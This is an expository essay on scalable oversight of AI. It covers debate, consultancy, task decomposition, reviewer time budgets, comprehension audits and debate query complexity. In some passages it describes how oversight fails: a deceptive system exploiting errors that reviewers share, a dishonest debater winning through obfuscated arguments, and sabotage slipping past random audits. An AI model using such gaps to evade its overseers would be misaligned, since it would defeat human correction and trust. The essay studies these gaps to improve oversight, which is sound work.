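Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure whether an oversight method rewards the agent for telling the truth. They run the method twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

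log p(true) − log p(false).

Suppose the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

The judge in this example sides with the agent whether it tells the truth or lies, so her accuracy would be 50% if a coin toss decided which side the agent took. But an agent that wanted her agreement would do better to tell the truth, and then she would be right every time. Judge accuracy doesn't measure this incentive. Under OpenTrust, by contrast, the judge can be very accurate even though she gives a probability of 1 to whatever the agent argues for. The difference is then log 1 − log 1 = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the truth.

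The logarithmic version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who believed a truthful agent with probability 0.08 and a liar with probability 0.06 would also produce a difference of 0.29, though she would not be very useful as a judge. The measure concerns incentives, so it makes most sense for methods used in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the agent's reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar shift and tests whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer.

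Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also ask whether the incentive will last as agents become more capable. They measure capability by the expected agent score, which is the average score an agent gets from the judge, weighted by how often it would argue for each side. If the agent in the example took each side half the time, its expected score would be half of (log 0.8 + log 0.6), or about −0.37, where scores closer to zero are better. The weights can also favour the side that scores higher. With the setting used for the published results, this agent would argue for the truth about 57% of the time. The researchers then check whether agents with higher expected scores also have larger score differences. If they do, more persuasive agents gain more from honesty, which is some reason to hope that the pattern will continue.

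### The results on 100 maths problems

The experiment used 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by an AI model. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the only judge. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge had no calculator, which made the agents more capable than the judge in a way that earlier debate experiments hadn't tried.

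The researchers scored their results with the Brier score instead of logarithms because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Their formula simplifies to twice p(true) minus p(false), the difference being taken first, so scores range from −2 to 2. For example, a p(true) of 0.8 and a p(false) of 0.6 give a score of 0.4.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
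| Judge answers without help | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored best, and neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke simultaneously made a significant difference. But its lead over the judge working alone was small. When two copies of the same model debate simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the agent's, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The scores then mean that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their experiment small and demonstrative.

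Consultancy did much worse than reading a single argument. The paper concludes that a judge who talks with the agent is easier to manipulate, at least when the judge is GPT-4o mini. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from the wording of the prompts. The consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and the prompt for the other agents didn't go that far.

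In debate, agents with higher expected scores also had larger score differences, which agrees with an earlier finding that more persuasive debaters lead judges to more truthful answers. However, five agents provide only weak evidence of a trend. Some of the association may also come from calculating both numbers from the same probabilities. When the judge in a simultaneous debate is more confident in the truth, the score difference rises and, with the study's weights, the expected score generally does too.

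A more basic limit is that nobody observed a dishonest model. The researchers told the agents which answer to defend, and assumed that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves reasonably like a genuinely deceptive one. A genuinely deceptive model might lie more skilfully, or only on the questions where the judge is weakest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and recommend that future work look at the worst score differences as well as the average, since a single missed deception could be catastrophic. They also warn that methods might do well in such experiments only because the questions have known answers.

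### From checkable questions to the others

All of these experiments need an answer key or an expert, even when they measure incentives, because someone has to know which answer is true before telling an agent to defend it. The $100,000 question has no answer key, so it is unclear whether the owner can learn anything about it from success on exam questions.

There is a reasonable case that an oversight method that works on questions with an answer key will also work on questions without one. An overseer who never sees the key can't rely on it, and she is in much the same position whether or not it exists, because she has a capable but unreliable model and no independent way to be certain of its answers. People trust scales with an unknown weight for a similar reason, after testing them on known ones. If an oversight method worked on law, medicine and Lojban without being adjusted for each,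 that would be some reason to expect it to work on the next subject.

Questions can also be partly checkable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert, and estimates an AI system's accuracy from complementary labels, each of which marks one answer as wrong. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has four possible answers and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system is wrong, it will pick the ruled-out answer a third of the time. If it does so on 10% of all questions, the experts can estimate that it is wrong on about 30% of them without knowing any of the correct answers.

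The case against testing on questions with answer keys is that oversight may work differently on other questions. Questions with answer keys tend to be short and factual. In the reading test, Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed that the model made more things up when a question was open to interpretation. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had to some extent been trained on that task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether debate, iterated amplification and similar proposals work for research tasks that are vague and hard to supervise.

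A method can also succeed for a reason that won't carry over to other models. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's first answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from the information it gave, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question a model, but it would fail against one that was consistently wrong or that lied carefully.

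The case against generalizing from such tests is stronger for open-ended questions, where bad results are more informative than good ones. If people can't catch a model's mistakes on contract law with 20 minutes of research, they are unlikely to catch its mistakes about which charity does the most good. If they can catch the contract law mistakes, whether they could also catch the charity mistakes depends largely on how they did it. Researchers could insert false claims about costs into the twenty-page report and count how many the reviewers find. This would properly test one part of the reviewers' job, but a report can get every cost right and still recommend the wrong charity, and no answer key would reveal that.

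## Human work hours as a resource

Q(h, m) measures human labour in hours and treats every hour as equal. But forty hours from one person are not equivalent to an hour each from forty strangers, because one person can remember what she read earlier. Ought avoids this problem by counting identical units of work, each of which is a call to H. H is a helpful worker whose only special knowledge comes from studying computer science in college and from the instructions and training she receives in advance. She reads a text on a computer terminal and has 15 minutes to type a reply. If she takes longer, the terminal returns "timeout". She remembers nothing from earlier tasks, so Ought can treat her as a function that turns one piece of text into another.

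A method for doing a task is then an algorithm, f(x, n), that takes a task x, calls H at most n times, runs any computation it needs between calls, and returns an answer. Four calls take at most an hour, so h is at most n/4. Theoretical work on debate similarly measures labour by the number of queries to a human judge.

### Building an answer from 15-minute tasks

The simplest f sends the task to H and returns her reply, which works only if she can do the whole task in 15 minutes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes stronger designs. In iteration, workers take turns, and each receives the task, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of calls left. In recursion, a worker sends sub-questions to other workers, who can ask sub-questions of their own. A worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 can ask for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and then ask for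 the sum of those two answers and 5,019. To keep the total number of calls within n, she gives each sub-question a share of her remaining calls and gets back any that are left over.

The time limit also restricts how much H can read. At 250 words a minute, she can read at most 3,750 words in fifteen minutes, so no worker could finish the twenty-page report on the $100,000, which might run to 10,000 words. Ought gets around this by replacing passages with pointers, labels that H can open or pass on unread. One worker can ask whether the figures in passage 1 support the claim in passage 2 without reading either passage, and other workers can do the reading.

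### What the simplifications leave out

Ought assumes that workers are well motivated, but acknowledges that incentives would be a big challenge in practice. Money may not be an easy solution. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told some participants about a possible £6 bonus for questioning the AI model well, and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, the bonus depended on whether the same model later did better on similar questions by imitating the participant's strategy, so more direct incentives might work better.

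Ought also assumes that each worker is available only briefly, so workers can't learn from long experience. A grantmaker who spends five years on animal welfare may develop a sense of which charities exaggerate, but may be unable to explain it in writing to someone who has 15 minutes to absorb it. Ought accepts this loss mainly because it wants to replace H with a trained model later.

Finally, Ought assumes that all workers have the same background knowledge. This leaves out differences in expertise, and so the question of who should do which task. It also leaves out variety among workers, which matters because people with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes.

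### Whether enough short tasks can solve anything

This definition of labour turns Ought's informal question about combining short pieces of work into the question of whether enough calls to H can solve any problem arbitrarily well. If they can, H is above what Ought calls a universality threshold. With a worker below the threshold, f could not solve some problems however many times it called her.

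Ought worries that f might contain ready-made answers. For example, f can run any computation between calls, so it could contain a chess program and play superb chess with n = 0, which would reveal nothing about H. The training that H receives in advance could also include the solution. Limiting f and the training materials to, say, ten pages in total would close most of these loopholes, but the question still wouldn't be precise, because the hardest answers would be no easier to judge.

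Ought expects the answer to be no, since a yes would mean that years of learning are never necessary. The best argument for a yes is that no single worker has to understand the whole subject. A physicist needs a month to learn a theory because she wants to know all of it, whereas a group could look up each part when a sub-question requires it. This works if somebody can tell which part that is. That may be the hardest step for a worker who has never studied physics, and looking things up doesn't obviously make it easier.

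### One wrong call in 156

Suppose the owner of the $100,000 uses recursion. The first worker splits her question into five, other workers split each of those into five, and others split each of the resulting 25 into five. The tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 nodes. At one 15-minute call each, that takes 39 hours and costs $1,170 at $30 an hour. But a worker who leaves after 15 minutes can't wait for the answers to her sub-questions. If a second worker combines the answers at each of the 31 nodes that branch, the total rises to 187 calls, or about 47 hours.

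Ought points out that the chance of at least one failed call rises with the number of calls, so a method has to amplify reliability along with capability. If all 156 calls must be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the whole tree succeeds with probability 0.99^156, or about 21%.

Requiring every call to be right is a strict standard, because a wrong figure in one of the 125 smallest tasks might not change which charity the report recommends, and the worker who receives it might notice the error. But splitting the task badly near the top can ruin all the work below it, and Ought warns that a serious mistake by the person at the top will make the overall answer wrong.

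Voting is an obvious remedy. If three workers do every node and the majority answer wins, a node fails only when at least two of them are wrong. With independent errors, that happens about 0.03% of the time instead of 1%. Voting triples the labour to 468 calls, or 117 hours, but the tree then succeeds about 95% of the time, whereas without voting it usually fails.

Voting only works, however, when workers' answers can match. Three workers will agree on 300 × 5,019, but if they have to split a question about charities into sub-questions, they may produce three different and sensible lists. Their errors must also differ, which conflicts with Ought's assumption that the workers are identical. If H is literally a function, it returns the same output for the same input, so three calls with the same text would repeat any mistake.

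Real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose each worker is still wrong 1% of the time, but everybody would make some of those errors, perhaps because they all consult the same misleading source. The tree's chance of success then depends heavily on how many errors they share.

| Share of errors that every worker makes | Best of three at every node | Limit with any number of voters |
|---|---|---|
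| None | 95% | almost 100% |
| A tenth | 82% | 86% |
| Half | 45% | 46% |
| All | 21% | 21% |

If half the errors are common to everyone, the owner could hire a thousand voters per node and still fail more often than not.

### Why people make the same mistakes

Workers who all see the same AI answer are prone to making the same mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave odds that the model's original answer was correct, before and after talking to the model. The conversation typically multiplied those odds by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. The odds moved less among participants who had first read arguments for both answers. Moving towards the model was reasonable, since participants knew it was usually correct. But if three reviewers check a claim with the same mistaken assistant, it will probably push all three towards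 the same error, and their vote will count that error three times.

This evidence is indirect, because Recchia and colleagues didn't have people vote. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared individuals with majority votes in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 952 test questions that people answered without AI help. Voting raised overall accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%, but it didn't help on two of the three sets of questions about detecting deception. On Web of Lies, individuals and majorities were both right 73.3% of the time. On SHADE-Arena, which concerns sabotage by AI agents, majorities did slightly worse than individuals (42.2% against 43.8%).

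If each of three people had an independent 73.3% chance of being right on every Web of Lies question, at least two of them would be right about 82% of the time. The actual majority vote was right less often than that. Some of the shortfall could be chance, since there were only 60 questions, but the most likely explanation is that certain questions mislead nearly everybody. Shared errors are a serious problem when people are trying to detect deception, because a deceptive system would have good reason to favor them.

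### Ought's experiments with short contributions

Ought (2018) started a short exploratory project called Relay while building Mosaic, a web app for recursive question-answering. It wanted to see how people would divide up a problem if they didn't have to use questions and answers. Relay resembles the iterative form of f. Each member of a team works on a hard problem for ten minutes and leaves notes for the next person. A typical problem is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. A good programmer might solve it in an afternoon but would make little progress in ten minutes.

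The groups had difficulty with the maths problems. Some participants spent their turns tidying up the notes and working out clear next steps for their successors. That may be sensible, but a lone programmer would spend those hours on the problem. It was unclear whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software, so the project provides little evidence about whether short contributions can work in general. It was more useful for learning what sort of software such teams need.

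By October 2019 Ought had stopped breaking down the tasks themselves and begun breaking down the evaluation of experts' work. In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a music critic thought of an album, while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole text proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Whenever the experts disagreed about one of those, a different judge used the same procedure to decide which expert was right. The experts could lie about anything except what the text said and where it said it.

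This suits oversight better, because an overseer needs to know whether an answer is good, which can be easier than producing it. It still takes many work hours. If every judge asked six questions, through three further levels of judges, settling one disagreement would take 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. More than 60 participants together worked over 150 hours a week on the experiments. At 15 minutes a judge, 150 hours is enough to settle only two disagreements.

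Ought (2020) reported on a simpler version in which participants evaluated short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument and did not see the review. With no argument below the main claim, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two layers of argument, they did better than chance across a range of settings by identifying implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

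That is a real but modest success for the idea. Nobody involved in the evaluation saw enough to judge the whole argument, yet the method beat chance on film reviews, though that is still far from 99% per step. Ought says the method can distinguish some valid arguments from some invalid ones, and describes its analysis as exploratory, with methodological limitations.

Checking steps separately could also miss errors that arise only when the steps are combined. An argument might use "effective" to mean cheap in one step and beneficial in the next, with each step plausible on its own. Ought raises this concern in its taxonomy, noting that some failures might go unnoticed because nobody can see the big picture. It suggests giving workers a record of the whole tree, which they could question like any other data. But understanding a large record through short tasks may require the same ability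 that the tree lacked, which Ought calls a possible bootstrapping issue.

### Handing out work that one can't do

When a task is split into subtasks, somebody has to choose the subtasks and judge the results. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) that outsourcing goes wrong by default when people hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves. If he is right, this problem arises every time a task is split.

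Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this "proves way too much", since most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced thinking. He said outsourcing often works because people can be confident that work is correct more easily than they can do it. Wentworth answered that most successful cases have another explanation: the client could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but medicine is standardised enough for doctors to notice when other doctors make serious mistakes.

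Paulson pointed to the iPhone and modern aircraft, which no individual could design alone. Wentworth thinks what matters is whether the person in charge could have done any individual piece, down to the level of standard products. He guesses that Steve Jobs basically could, and that Boeing has nobody like that, so its planes are "probably wildly suboptimal". This concedes a good deal, because those planes still carry passengers across oceans, so outsourcing that fails by his standard can still produce plenty of useful work.

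Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, more helpfully distinguished how hard a task is to do from how hard it is to verify. The Apollo 11 mission was very hard to design, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing how to build a rocket. On this view, a non-expert can outsource any achievable task if he can split it into parts whose success he can verify and offer a reward that attracts capable people. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because in his time there was no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

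Johnswentworth mostly agreed with this, and added that people can verify more as they come to understand a subject better. He was less receptive to the suggestion that people might also outsource the verification plan. If a client can't judge a drawing because she doesn't understand lines and colours, she should practise drawing lines herself, because hiring someone to plan how to judge drawings won't give her that understanding.

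Recognising bad work isn't enough to get good work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app and could see that it was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent. He could have kept hiring developers until one delivered a good app, which would have been an expensive way to turn money into quality. The owner of the $100,000 lacks even this option, because a bad recommendation doesn't fail visibly the way a buggy app does.

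Xu and colleagues' experiment includes a direct test of splitting tasks, although an AI model did the splitting. GPT-5-mini divided each of its lowest-confidence questions into subtasks, about nine on average, and sent the lowest-confidence 20% of the subtasks to people. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on a reading test and by 10 on questions that need web searches, but it fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on detecting deception.

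In the failure on deception, the task was to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, but the model produced subtasks about gardening. Nobody working on the subtasks was asked about the AI's behaviour, so even careful work could not have answered the original question. The example shows how a plausible way of splitting a task can waste all the labour spent on the subtasks. The exact size of the individual percentages means little, because they come from a small set of difficult questions spread over eight datasets.

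### How much labour each action can have

Most of these arguments concern tasks that people might never be able to judge. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on such tasks. He considers it more central that AI systems may take so many actions that people don't have time to investigate them all, even though they would understand any one action if they investigated it for long enough.

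When an AI agent submits a change to a company's software, a reviewer can read the code, the tests and the agent's record of what it did. Given a month, she would probably find out whether the change is harmful, but she may have only ten minutes. Shlegeris thinks that the early AI systems capable of transforming the world may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that one of their dangerous actions would escape notice if a developer spent its whole budget checking it, but very plausible given the budget each action actually gets.

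For extremely subtle actions, it makes no practical difference whether a check is impossible or would take more human hours than the entire project. In other cases, the distinction changes what makes a method good. Shlegeris considers a method valuable if it gives better oversight for the same human time, or equally good oversight for less. A developer with a fixed number of human hours h needs Q to be high at that h.

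Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of reviewers' time. That allows 36 seconds for each of a million actions. A judgment from the 156-call tree takes 39 hours, so the same 10,000 hours would cover only 256 of them. Shlegeris notes that larger models may learn from fewer examples, in which case the best way to train them could be with a small number of very time-consuming judgments. A thousand judgments could take ten hours each. But using fewer judgments works only for training, because an agent that might delete a database needs a check on that action, however well somebody judged a thousand others.

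Shlegeris also separates throughput from delay. A method has too little throughput if it can't produce enough judgments of a given quality within the budget, and too much delay if the judgments arrive too late. Delay matters when agents have to wait for permission to act, and when a model is supposed to learn from each judgment before its next attempt.

Total labour and elapsed time can differ. In a relay, each worker waits for the one before, so 156 calls of 15 minutes take 39 hours. In a tree, workers on the same level can work at the same time. Going down four levels and back up three takes seven 15-minute steps, or an hour and three-quarters. The tree needs slightly more labour, about 47 hours with separate workers to combine the answers, and 125 people available at once. Best-of-three voting triples the labour but adds no delay if the voters work simultaneously. Even so, an agent that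 waited an hour and three-quarters before every action would be of little use.

### What reviewers do with their time

If affordable labour is the main constraint, people with enough time to look should catch most of the mistakes they can understand. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people using a coding agent for short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could inspect the code, run their own tests and continue until they were satisfied.

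Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

People who found a defect then had to correct it and test the correction, so some of their extra time was a result of success. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough for the rest to succeed. The researchers' breakdown of where people went wrong is more informative.

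| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Two more participants corrected the defect in other ways. In 23 cases people did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error. Someone who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund could find it in seconds, because the balance should be zero.

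These results support Shlegeris on one point, since a competent programmer could easily have understood the defects. They also suggest that a larger time budget might go unused. The participants were free to continue past six minutes, but they stopped because the code looked right to them, and people who feel confident have no reason to spend more hours. One participant saw no need for more effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, a situation that Ought's assumption of motivated workers leaves out.

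The workers also differed in skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People improved from 28% to 51% after seeing the results of their first three tasks, mostly because they targeted their checks better and interpreted the evidence better, though they were no more likely to check. An hour of review therefore accomplishes more after feedback, and a count of hours doesn't reflect this.

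The study used small tasks with planted defects. The detection rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. Larger projects would probably be harder to review, but professionals working on their own software would know it better and have more to lose.

### Spending the hours where they help

Limited review hours would catch more errors if reviewers could concentrate on the actions most likely to be wrong. The 2025 study of Gemini's factual errors got a useful gain by sending people the sentences where the AI rater was least confident. Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on reading, general knowledge, difficult science and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, but the best way of dividing the questions between it and people raised that only to 69.3%.

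Part of the explanation is that people had little to add, since they were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect division of questions between people and the model would have reached about 78% accuracy. The method achieved hardly any of that possible gain because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at indicating its mistakes. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy on the questions where the model was least confident rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain came mostly from questions the model had already got right.

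The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have contributed more, especially on the science questions. The study was also far too small to establish whether a gain of 0.4 points is real. Its lesson for oversight is that saving human hours requires some way to decide where to use them, and a model's own confidence may be a poor guide in the cases people most want to check.

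A reviewer who has no good signal of which work most needs checking can still examine a random sample thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a contribution, which might be an experiment or a component built from hundreds of code changes, and question the people responsible for it. Those people have to explain at short notice how it works and why they designed it that way, without getting answers from an AI assistant. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until they can.

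Random audits save labour by testing whether people understand what they approve, instead of rechecking every change. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. At the suggested maximum of 90 minutes each, 17 meetings would last about 25 hours in total. The labour required is that time multiplied by the number of people in the room, plus the auditors' preparation.

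By the same arithmetic, if one in a thousand contributions were bad, it would take about 4,600 random audits to have a 99% chance of selecting at least one bad contribution. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company has generally stopped understanding its own code, but they are a poor defence against a single act of sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using warning signs to choose what to audit when failures are rare, which again requires a good signal.

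Figures from open-source AI projects suggest that reviewers are more overstretched than idle. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Multiplying the two gives only a crude estimate, because they cover different sets of changes, but it suggests that people are writing at least as many comments as before and spreading them over nearly three times as much code. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use received a human review throughout the period, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline in comments per line.

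Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues say that the grading standards are immature. Audits would avoid most of the delay of approving every action, since work continues unless a contribution fails an audit. But an agent may already have done damage by the time anyone asks the people responsible to explain its code.

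## How many human judgments a debate needs

Researchers who study debate mathematically measure the judge's work in queries, each of which is a request for one small piece of evidence or judgment. Counting queries lets them prove how much work a verdict requires, which is hard to do with hours because the amount of review done in an hour varies widely. Under strong assumptions, a judge can settle a dispute about a trillion-step computation by reading 43 bits.

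### The rules of a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems to give honest answers. Two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning, and only one can win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

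Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the reply that the other will find hardest to answer, so the debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments and skips others, such as which place has better beaches. If both agents are strong enough, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which is the better player.

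Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem about an idealised debate, in which a computer program replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate produces the right answer. A fast judge can therefore get correct answers to questions that might take exponentially longer to work out, as long as the debaters play perfectly.

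A debate can settle a question about a trillion numbers with the judge testing only one of them. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). She also has to say how many are in the lower half of that range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does the subtractions and checks whether that number is prime.

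Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also doesn't show that debate minimises the judge's labour. It only limits the judge to polynomial time, which could mean a second or a century, and a human judge's time is expensive.

### Checking one step out of a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does. The debate itself can be any length.

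Their main tool is cross-examination. They treat a computation as a network of tiny steps, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND step, for example, gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Alice writes out the result of every step, ending with the final answer. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks only at that step. If Alice has written that 1 AND 0 gives 1, she loses, and the judge doesn't need to know what the computation was for.

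If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so an honest Bob can always point to a wrong step. If all her steps are correct, any step a dishonest Bob points to will pass.

The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log2(size) bits, where size is the number of steps in the computation, and then three more bits for the step's result and its two inputs. This takes at most log2(size) + 3 queries, one per bit. A computation of 2^20 steps, about a million, needs at most 23 queries, and one of 2^40 steps needs at most 43. Making a computation ten times larger adds only three or four queries. The imaginary relay of workers on the $100,000 question scaled much worse, because each fixed improvement in its answer took ten times the hours.

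The judge has even less to think about than the 23 queries suggest, because 20 of them only tell her where to look. If Bob could highlight the disputed step on her screen, she would have only three bits to check, regardless of whether the computation had a million steps or a trillion. Alice and Bob do nearly all of the work, since Alice has to write everything out and Bob has to find the mistake.

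The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would have to do a long calculation at the end of a debate, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with extra information of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not its content. So debate needs very few queries to solve any problem it can solve with a polynomial-time judge.

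The number of human judgments provably can't be much lower. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs at least log2(n) queries. She must be able to read each bit in some possible debate, and with k queries per debate she can reach fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. Letting her choose at random what to read saves at most three queries, even if she is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

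According to the 2026 paper, a debate over a question a million bits long needs at least about 20 queries, however complex the problem. If the judge's own calculation would have taken n² steps, where n is the question's length in bits, the proof shows that 43 queries are enough, and for n³ steps, 63. Nobody knows whether any of these problems need more than the minimum. Proving that some explicit problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs even log2(n) + 6 queries would be a breakthrough in the study of how large circuits must be, a different branch of computer science.

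These theorems show how few human judgments a correct verdict needs as the work under review gets larger. They don't show that Q rises with h. Once the judge has made her 23 queries, the verdict is right and a 24th query adds nothing, just as more hours add nothing once she has checked that two numbers multiply to a given product.

### An honest debater with limited time

All of this assumes that the honest debater can find the truth and defend it. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is false, so he more or less has to count the primes himself. He can do that with unlimited computing power, but a real AI system might not be able to.

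In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe protocols in which the honest debater does only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. They model human judgment as an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can inspect. One of their examples is an AI-written contract, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Having experts read the whole contract for a single training label would be prohibitively expensive. In a debate, one model defends the contract, the other picks out a passage, and people read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

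This works only if people could have verified everything by reading it all. The debaters must also be good at predicting what a human would say about any passage, because they rely on these predictions constantly and rarely ask the human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

A debate needs more human judgments when people answer the same question differently. If they always agreed, a small, constant number would be enough. The 2023 paper gives the example of a model that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, a group of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

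How accurate Alice's prediction has to be depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to individual human judgments. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². In the published protocol, when K is 1, Alice's prediction has to be right to within 1/600, and the judge checks it with about 20 million human answers, which would take roughly 330,000 hours at a minute each.

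The constants in the proof are probably far from the best possible, and a computer-checked version uses different ones. But measuring an opinion to within 1/600 by simple polling would take hundreds of thousands of answers. "Constant" means only that the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the contract. If K does grow, the saving shrinks, and it disappears once K is about the square root of the number of steps.

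### Lies that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win when the argument is too large to write out. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that one part must be false, but neither debater can work out which.

In their example, Alice claims that a 300-digit number is prime. Bob knows it isn't, because quick tests can show this without finding any factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't find the factor, so he has to guess which half to dispute. He faces the same choice about 500 times before they reach a single candidate that the judge can test by division. If he guesses at random, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 2^500.

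The judge would need only one easy query if Bob knew where to send her. She can't treat his failure as proof that Alice is right or as a reason for suspicion, because an honest Alice with a real prime could make the same argument. There are better ways to answer this question, but there may not be for others.

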